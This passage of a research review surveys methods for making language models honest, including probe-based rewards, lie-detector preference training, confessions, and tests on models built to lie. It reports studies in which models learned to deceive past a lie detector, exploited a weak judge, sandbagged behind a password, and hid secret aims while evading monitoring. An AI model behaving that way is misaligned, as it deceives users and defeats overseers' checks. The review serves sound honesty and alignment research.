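All the existing methods did significantly worse under two other conditions than on ordinary benchmarks. The first was unbalanced data, which is common in practice. For example, nearly all of the available computer commands may be safe when the task is to find the malicious ones. The second was questions with no factual answer, which a good method should give middling scores instead of a confident verdict. Combining several self-labelled predictors, or adding correct labels from an easier task, helped only sometimes.

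*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to survey questions, where the task was to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as people in Turkey or Jordan. On two surveys, ICM's labels led to accuracies of 71.7% and 81.9%, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for the real responses. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent led to lower accuracy. So ICM can recover a group's beliefs roughly as readily as the truth, and the prompt and the data determine which it finds.

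### Training towards a target representation

Labels can also come from activations. Zou and colleagues, who steered models with contrast vectors, developed a form of fine-tuning that makes a model produce the steered activations by itself. For each input x, they compute the activations h₀(x) of the original model and add a multiple of the contrast vector v. They then train a small set of extra weights so that the new activations h(x) come close to this target, by minimising

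‖h(x) − (h₀(x) + αv)‖².

After training, the model no longer needs the extra runs with opposite prompts that made contrast vectors compute-intensive. But the loss is calculated from activations, not answers, so as with steering, the answers improve only if the later layers respond to the changed activations.

### A probe's score as a reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train the model's behaviour rather than its activations. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these labels. One probe finds the claims in a text, and a second estimates whether each is false, with an AUROC of 0.94.

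When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes then score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The training reward is this score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings for readability and keeping to the topic.

With the whole system running, Gemma's false claims fell by 58%, but most of this didn't come from a change in how the trained model writes. The parts were:

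- 10 points because the trained model made fewer false claims in the first place,
- 35 points because the system inserted corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful,
- 13 points because the retractions and corrections removed errors.

These figures also depend on choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The untrained Gemma had a reduction of around 30% with the same probes and inserted corrections. The trained model on its own is the fairest measure of how training changed the weights, and its gain was a modest 10%. Much of the gain in the self-scored biographies came from saying less, but this one did not, since the model made 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. Scores on standard tests hardly changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU.

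The probes' main advantage was cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the judge, compared with $3,800 with the probes. The probes were also more accurate than Gemma's own written ratings. When each was used to choose among 256 attempted corrections, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. However, the probes had been trained on Gemini's verdicts, while Gemma had no training for its ratings. Those verdicts bring outside information into the reward, so this is only partly training on the model's own judgement.

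### Changing the signal instead of the answers

A probe is useful because it gives evidence about the model that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Training on the probe's score can remove this independence. The score can rise because the model replaces a false answer with a true one, or because it represents the same false answer differently. Researchers can't tell which happened from the score alone. The risk is most direct when training towards a target representation, since the purpose of that method is to change the activations.

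To prevent the trained model from gaining reward by changing its own activations, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could still have written text that the probes overrated, but Gemini's checks found fewer false claims, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. However, Gemini had also supplied the probes' training labels, so any tendency it has to miss certain false claims would affect both the probes and the checks.

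Comparing truth probes from before and after training would give more direct evidence, but the comparison needs a control. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned five models on correct or incorrect answers and found that a probe could detect the effect of fine-tuning on the activations almost perfectly from the first layer on, whatever the data contained. A difference between a model's activations before and after training is therefore weak evidence that its representation of truth has changed, unless fine-tuning on unrelated text produces a smaller difference.

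### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025) test this danger most fully in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant has background information and a user asks about it. In one, an app's log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. Each example has a truthful reply and a deceptive one that contradicts the background information.

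A linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B served as a lie detector and helped decide which reply counted as preferred. The simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie, but seldom when the detector caught it. So the training rewarded undetected lies more than honesty, as might happen when raters like pleasant answers and can't check them.

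The outcome depended mainly on the share of lies that the detector caught and on the training method. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies. The other method, GRPO, has the model write its own replies during training and rewards the better ones, so the model explores far more. These results come from 100 test prompts for each trained model:

| Method | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
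| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly when the detector caught less than about 70 to 75% of lies. More than 85% of the trained model's replies were then deceptive, and the detector used in training missed most of them. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.

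The strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model also affected honesty. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty kept models trained with GRPO almost entirely honest, while a weak one left about 90% of their replies deceptive and undetected. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

The detector's threshold can determine whether training produces an honest model or a deceptive one. When Cundy and Gleave allowed the detector to flag one honest reply in 1,000, it caught about 68% of lies, compared with about 91% when they allowed one in 100. A developer who wants to spare reviewers from false alarms would choose the first setting, which misses more lies, and might get a deceptive model as a result.

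The detector labelled the replies before training, using the original model's activations, so the trained models could not change its readings by changing their own activations. Some still became deceptive, so freezing the probe is not enough to prevent deception. Prasad and colleagues' better result may owe as much to their incentives as to the frozen probe, because they gave a false claim that fooled the probe no more reward than a true one, whereas Cundy and Gleave's raters preferred the false one.

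The lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments all contradicted information in the prompt, which makes them easier to detect than false statements about the world. Results for models with one and three billion parameters showed no clear trend with size. Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and a second detector that isn't used in training.

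### What self-made labels can't supply

Suppose a model asked to name Australia's capital answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" the rest. Training that rewards its most frequent answer can push the 60% towards 100%, so the model reliably gives the answer it already favoured. If the model instead answers "Sydney" 70% of the time, the same training can make it wrong every time and more confident.

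The inequality that Zhao and colleagues applied to reasoning also applies here. A program computes the labels from the model and the unlabelled claims, so the labels can't contain more information about the right answers than the model and the claims do. Training on the labels can only change which part of that information reaches the output.

Self-made labels can fall behind correct ones when the training set is larger. In Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, they worked nearly as well as correct labels with about 2,000 examples. Increasing the set to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly another ten percentage points with correct labels, but with self-made labels it mostly brought no further gain or made the model collapse to near-guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger runs taught the model something new. Wen and colleagues saw a similar difference in their reward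 models. On two hard tests, most versions did little better than guessing, but a Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

Some false beliefs could still disappear if the model holds other beliefs that conflict with them. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital may also have learned that the country's parliament sits in Canberra, and a search for coherent labels might lead it to choose Canberra as the capital. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect coherence to help. It treats the pretrained model as the best available starting guess about how the data arose, and the most coherent behaviour as the simplest one given that guess. Coherence cannot correct the guess itself where it is wrong. If the training data repeated a misconception everywhere and nothing else conflicted with it, the model would give the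 misconception a high confidence score and coherent labels, and training on those labels would strengthen it.

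## Rewarding truthful answers and honest reports

A person or program with the right answers can mark a model's answers during training and reward the correct ones. This can correct a misconception that fits everything else the model has learned, which labels made by the model itself can't do. Most marking schemes treat "I don't know" as a failure, which affects what the model learns to do when it is unsure.

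### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that declining to answer is then never the best choice. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, while declining always scores 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday raises the expected score, although a model that guessed on 365 such questions would average one correct date and 364 false ones.

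Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of marking. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contains invented facts. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

The errors themselves begin in pretraining. Suppose someone uses a pretrained model to sort a half-and-half mix of valid and invalid statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

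share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly − two correction terms.

The correction terms are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. In that case, if the model misjudges whether claims about birthdays are true 10% of the time, about 20% or more of the birthday claims it generates will be false. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text poorly. Later training therefore has to teach the model to decline to answer, but the usual marking rewards guessing.

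### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model what it is. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so that a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds, and the model that is 70% sure should then answer.)

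Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for wrong answers. The proposal's new step is to state the threshold in the prompts of existing benchmarks. The same model can then do best at every threshold by declining to answer more often as the threshold rises, and testers can check whether it does. If the threshold isn't stated, a cautious model does best under one penalty and a bold model under another. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models can adjust to a stated threshold in this way.

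Villuri and colleagues adjusted logit thresholds from outside the model. Here the model has to apply the threshold itself, so it needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right, and that estimate must be able to influence what it writes.

### One reward each for right, wrong and declined answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a scheme of this kind as a training reward in *TruthRL*. A correct answer earns +1, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. This is the same as setting t to 0.5, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. For comparison, they trained models with a binary reward, which gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

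They trained with GRPO, the method that made some of Cundy and Gleave's models deceptive. The model writes a group of responses to each question, and the training compares each response's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In a group with one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the binary reward gives both −1, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. The three-way reward gives −1 to the wrong answer and 0 to "I don't know". The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so A is −1 for the wrong answer and +1 for declining.

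In a larger group, declining has a positive A if wrong answers outnumber correct ones, because the average is then below zero, and a negative A if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. The training thus applies the 50% threshold without anyone measuring the model's confidence.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on questions from CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the averages for Llama over all four, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

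| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No documents, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| No documents, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| No documents, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| With retrieved documents, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
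| With retrieved documents, three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost no "I don't know" responses. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by six to eight points and removed more than half of the errors. Without documents, Llama answered 51.5% of questions after this training, down from 85.2%, but its correct answers fell by only about one point. Declining at random would have lowered them by about 13 points, so it mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell slightly more, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

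On CRAG questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, most of the gain came from more correct answers. These rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, an increase that caution alone can't produce, while declined answers rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

The reward for declining sets how confident the model should be before it answers. If declining earns a, the model should answer when its probability of being correct, p, is above (1 + a)/2, so values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 put the threshold at 25%, 50% and 75%. With retrieved documents, Llama declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions after training with these values. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is best, but their measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, also gives declining zero points. If each declined question counted as half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would beat the one trained with zero by 51.6 to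 49.2.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A single threshold can't suit every user, since a doctor may need more certainty than someone settling a bet. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence q after each answer, so that users can choose their own threshold. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

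If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p[1 − (q − 1)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true confidence. If it is 70% sure, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45 and stating 100% earns 0.40. The highest average reward for an answer is p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

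The model can't gain by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Doing so makes the squared term vanish, but it earns exactly 0, and any answer with some chance of being right can earn more. Some other ways of grading confidence would reward this strategy. If log q replaced the squared term for correct answers and log(1 − q) replaced it for wrong ones, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0%.

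Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | Correct | AUROC of stated confidence | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
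| HotpotQA, reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Other sets, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Other sets, reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other sets, reward with confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 overstates the improvement, because a model that stated 62% confidence after every answer would also have an error near zero. The average squared error fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but stating 62% every time would have lowered it to 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model less confident overall, which resembles moving a threshold, and a smaller part came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

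Some of that ability may come from detecting that the prompt is missing a paragraph. This can't explain the AUROC of 0.68 on the other sets, where no paragraphs were missing, but the model's confidence on those sets was still off by an average of 21 percentage points.

### When nobody can check the answer

Both kinds of reward need someone who can tell whether an answer is correct. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that rewards can't teach honesty without such a check. In their example, a user asks what "Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study" concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to give the study's conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't. A checker who lacks the resources to find out whether it exists will give a plausible answer the same reward in both cases, so the reward can't teach the model to treat them differently.

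Mason and Anand limit this result to checks on a model already in use, because the people who prepare training data can spend longer on each example. The same reasoning still applies to any training question that nobody can answer. However, a model might still learn to decline to answer questions that people can check, and then do the same with questions they can't. Probes can also replace the checker, as in Prasad and colleagues' training, but their probes learned from answers that another model had checked.

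Without training of this kind, models can be more confident when they are wrong. Mason and Anand found this tendency in four families of models, whose stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.28 to 0.36, where guessing would score 0.5. Their test included questions about made-up things that sounded real, such as a syndrome with an invented name, and confidence was highest on these. On more ordinary questions, Damani and colleagues found that a Qwen model without this training did slightly better than guessing, at 0.54. Mason and Anand attribute their result to training for fluent text, and claim that no training signal would make a model that outputs only text give both accurate answers and accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues' results contradict that claim, at least where a checker has the answers.

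### Confessions

When nobody can fully check an answer, developers can still ask the model to report how it produced the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model must list the instructions and goals the answer should have met, assess whether the answer met each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

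A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a faked result earns 1 if nobody notices and 0 if the model admits to it. With a single reward, admitting the fake lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so training teaches the model not to admit it. With separate rewards, the answer still earns 1, and an accurate confession earns more than a false one.

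In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first sentence had 11 words. The model reported in its confession that it had not met the word-count requirement.

On average across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. According to OpenAI, nearly all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also can't reveal false beliefs that the model still holds.

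In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit this judge, so its answers seemed to the judge to improve while a stronger judge found them getting worse. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI thinks this happened because a true account backed by evidence is easier to write than a coherent invention that gets past the judge. Christiano similarly hoped that, for truth probes, reporting the truth would be a simpler rule than producing answers that merely look right.

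That explanation is most convincing when the evidence is in the conversation. Even a weak judge can count the words in a sentence, for example. But when the judge can't see what the model did or knew, an invented account might be just as easy to write as a true one. OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept. Confessions also reveal misbehaviour only after it has happened.

Confessions address one weakness of lie detectors. Anthropic notes that a lie detector scores only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. OpenAI's reward model also scores whether the confession's list of goals is complete, which rewards the model for including a goal it could otherwise have left out.

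### Training a model to admit factual mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, asked whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes would also admit to a hidden aim. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each. In one, the assistant answers correctly and confirms its answer when the user asks whether it was true. In the other, it gives a false answer and then admits that the answer was false. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, including the false answers.

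They then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim. In one, it had to book trips for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, although the flights cost far more, and keep this confidential. In another, it had to share the user's location with an outside email address. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

GPT-4.1's F1 score, the usual measure for such a test, rose from 0 to 0.98 with training. The score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of admissions that were correct and R is the share of hidden aims that the model admitted. The original model never admitted a hidden aim, while the trained model almost always did. When there was no hidden aim, the trained model falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time.

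Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the model's hidden aim, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, this was still true after the researchers gave the model a cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something. But the model pursued its hidden aims as successfully as before and evaded monitoring as often.

Part of the effect may come from weaker obedience. The trained model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Keeping the aim secret was itself a system instruction, so a less obedient model would reveal more. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause. The hidden aims they tested also came from the prompt, and a model that acquired an aim during training might be unable to describe it.

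### A comparison on models built to be dishonest

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from Anthropic, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering in five settings.

- In MASK, a prompt gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a role, such as campaign staffer, with a reason to mislead.
- In a second setting, the same model answers multiple-choice questions from users who imply that they want to cause harm. The researchers kept only questions that it answered correctly for neutral users and wrongly for these ones.
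- A third model had trained to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password.
- A fourth had trained to follow encrypted instructions and to deny having received any.
- A fifth, based on Claude Haiku 3.5, had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim.

None of the methods could use correct answers or honest examples from these settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can supply them. In the main fine-tuning conversations, the system prompt instructed the model to deceive, for example by playing down dangerous faults as an automotive assistant. The model learned to admit that it had these instructions when asked about its aims. In a second set of conversations, it learned to admit that an earlier reply had been misleading.

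After this fine-tuning, the average share of honest answers across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%. It reached 65% when the researchers also added a prompt saying that the model was in an "honest-only" mode. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as code, helped clearly less, so the gain didn't come only from the models forgetting their training to lie. Honesty instructions had hardly helped in the tests by Long and colleagues, but those tests gave the models no reason to mislead.

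The combined method reached about 80% or more in three settings. The hidden aim was the hardest to draw out, with 36% honest answers after fine-tuning and 10% with prompting. But asking the model with the hidden aim four times, using an honesty prompt, produced at least one honest answer about as often as the best method did in a single attempt. Repeated asking would be useful to an auditor who can check which of the four answers is true.

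Wang and colleagues found that steering with an honesty direction raised honesty less than the best fine-tuning did. This wasn't a strong test of steering, because they calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. They warn that the methods that did badly might work better with more development.

They also tested lie detection by showing each model its own transcript in a new context and asking whether it contained falsehoods. This detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82, even though three of the models had been trained to lie. Honesty fine-tuning and an honesty prompt raised the score to 0.88, while steering lowered it to 0.54. The researchers dropped linear probes after poor early results. In other tests, Anthropic found that fine-tuned lie detectors barely beat prompted ones, and that larger prompted models often did better than both.

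All of this assumes that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the words without any belief about the sky. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that many models built for such research fail to meet this requirement. For most of the seven model families it surveys, there was only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Wang and colleagues checked that their models could answer correctly under other conditions, but concede that this is weaker evidence for the password model, which normally answers wrongly.

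Casademunt and colleagues (2026) tested similar methods on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whose training makes them censor politically sensitive topics. These models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give correct ones, so they seem to have the knowledge. Because their dishonesty arose from a developer's ordinary training, they are a more realistic test than models built to lie.

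### Truth signal, caution or style

A model that scores better under any of these rewards may have learned to use its truth signal, to be more cautious, or to write in the style of an honest answer. Wei and colleagues' tests show how different the first two can be. They compared their three-way reward with R-Tuning, an earlier method that teaches a model to write "I don't know" for every training question it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. Before training, Llama solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. After training with the three-way reward, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

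R-Tuning taught the model a general habit of declining. Under the three-way reward, declining earns less on average than answering wherever the model is usually right, so the model has to distinguish between questions. But it might do so by recognising subjects on which it often fails, such as obscure athletes, without judging its particular answer. Comparing the model's confidence in several answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, would show whether it judges the answers themselves, because a cue about the subject is the same for every answer and can't help the model rank the correct one first.

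A model can also learn to confess whether or not it made an error. When Wang and colleagues had the password model continue conversations in which it had given a wrong solution, it admitted the error 77% of the time, but it also "admitted" errors in 40% of its correct solutions. Counting only the admissions after wrong solutions would make this model look far more honest than it is. By contrast, Li and colleagues' model almost never confessed to an aim it didn't have.

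Another experiment by Li and colleagues gives the best evidence about what a model learns from such training. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer, which suggests that the model believed it. In one version of the training data, the assistant called this favoured answer false and the correct answer true. After this training, the model mostly stopped admitting to hidden aims. The other version reversed these labels to match the model's apparent belief. Much of the model's tendency to admit to hidden aims then returned, even though it was learning to affirm falsehoods.

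For honesty, it mattered more that a report matched the model's belief than that it matched the world. Training that rewards true answers usually encourages both, because the model believes the correct answer on most questions. When it is confidently wrong, though, the reward may teach it to write something it doesn't believe. More accurate beliefs don't automatically make a model more honest, either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models had more accurate beliefs than smaller ones but were no more honest about them.

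Even a perfectly calibrated model may be predicting what the checker will accept rather than what is true. In Damani and colleagues' proof, p is the probability that the checker will mark an answer correct. If the answer key lists a popular misconception as correct, the model gets the highest reward by giving that misconception and stating high confidence in it.

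## Whether the recovered signal is the model's belief or human opinion

Researchers have tested nearly every method so far on questions they could answer themselves. A well-informed person would usually give the true answer to such questions, so a signal that predicts human opinion can pass the same tests as a signal for what the model believes. The two signals would differ only on questions where people don't know the answer or get it wrong, which is also where a more knowledgeable model would be most useful.

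### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge" through the thought experiment about cameras, in which an AI protects a diamond in an imaginary building called the SmartVault. The prediction model takes the camera's video and a planned sequence of actions as input. The developers add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the prediction model's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for a person to be sure of the answer.

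This training could produce a direct translator, which uses the prediction model's computations to describe what is happening in human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

| | Camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
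| Training: a thief carries the diamond out | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a photo over the lens and takes the diamond | Photo with visible tape | No | No | No |
| New case: a thief fakes the video through a hardware fault nobody understands, and takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose both reporters give their answers a probability of 99%. Each then has a loss of log₂(1/0.99) = 0.014 bits per training question, so the training loss does not favour the translator. A mistake in the labels would favour the simulator. If a fooled person labelled a stolen diamond as safe and the simulator predicted this with 99% confidence, its loss would still be 0.014 bits, while the translator, which gave that label a probability of 1%, would have a loss of log₂(1/0.01) = 6.6 bits.

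Christiano and colleagues looked for better training data and found a possible failure each time. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulated the onlookers would get these cases wrong. One that simulated a person who checks for every trick people could think of would get them right, but it would still miss a trick beyond human understanding. AI assistants could teach people more before they label the data, but explaining everything the vault's AI has learned in human terms might take far more computation than training that AI did. People could also adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the video, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", in which case they couldn't use it to answer the question.

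Christiano and colleagues concluded that training has to favour the translator for some reason other than its answers on the training data. One suggestion, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical camera images. The diamond is safe in one world, but in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn this reward by responding to any hidden difference between the worlds, even one unrelated to the diamond.

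### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and his co-authors tried to avoid human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, whoever judges them. It has four steps.

1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and record the activations at the last token of each.
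2. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.
3. Fit a linear probe p whose outputs for the two texts add up to one and are not both near one half.
4. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and read a result above 0.5 as "yes".

The third step minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

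The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, four possible outputs would score as follows.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

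The last row has the lowest loss, even though its answer is that cats are not mammals. The loss measures consistency and confidence, so a probe that gets every answer backwards can do as well as one that gets them all right. Burns and his co-authors chose whichever reading of the probe was more accurate on the test questions. This uses the correct answers, but only to decide which side means "true". They also describe a way to decide this without them, in principle, using statements joined by "and".

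The subtraction in the second step is necessary because a probe could otherwise reach zero loss using only the final word. It could detect "Yes" and output 1 for every x⁺ and 0 for every x⁻, without any information about cats.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction to the decision threshold, so CCS gained 4 points over the fairer baseline. That is about a quarter of the gap between the corrected baseline and a probe trained on correct labels, which reached 83.7%. One model, T5, improved by 12.7 points and accounts for more than half of the average gain, while RoBERTa got 2.2 points worse.

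The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions answered wrongly. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that a model keeps its knowledge when it answers falsely, because the wrong examples barely affected most of the other models. Correct examples also had a similar effect to wrong ones, so the prefix may have lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy more by disrupting it than by leading it to imitate wrong answers. CCS was robust only when it read activations from the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. When it read the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

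### Other features that satisfy the loss

CCS relies on the claim that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't support this claim. Suppose h is any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z, and a probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of its loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is 0 because either h or 1 − h is zero. In the example, the probe answers "yes" to every question with a z in it, and no probe can have a lower loss.

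The proof doesn't show that CCS would find such a probe, or that the probe could be linear. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so a direction for "contains a z" would give them the same score. A linear probe would work only if the activations had a direction for the property combined with the last word, such as "contains a z and ends in Yes, or does neither". Whether models form such combinations is an empirical question.

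Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by the label "positive" or "negative", and then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random. CCS and two simpler methods classified the reviews well without the extra word, but fell to chance with it. The simpler methods sorted the texts by the extra word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some did it with perfect accuracy.

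A more realistic test added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt had introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made her opinion a good predictor of the next label. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may only detect whether the two opinion words in the text are the same, rather than represent Alice's opinion.

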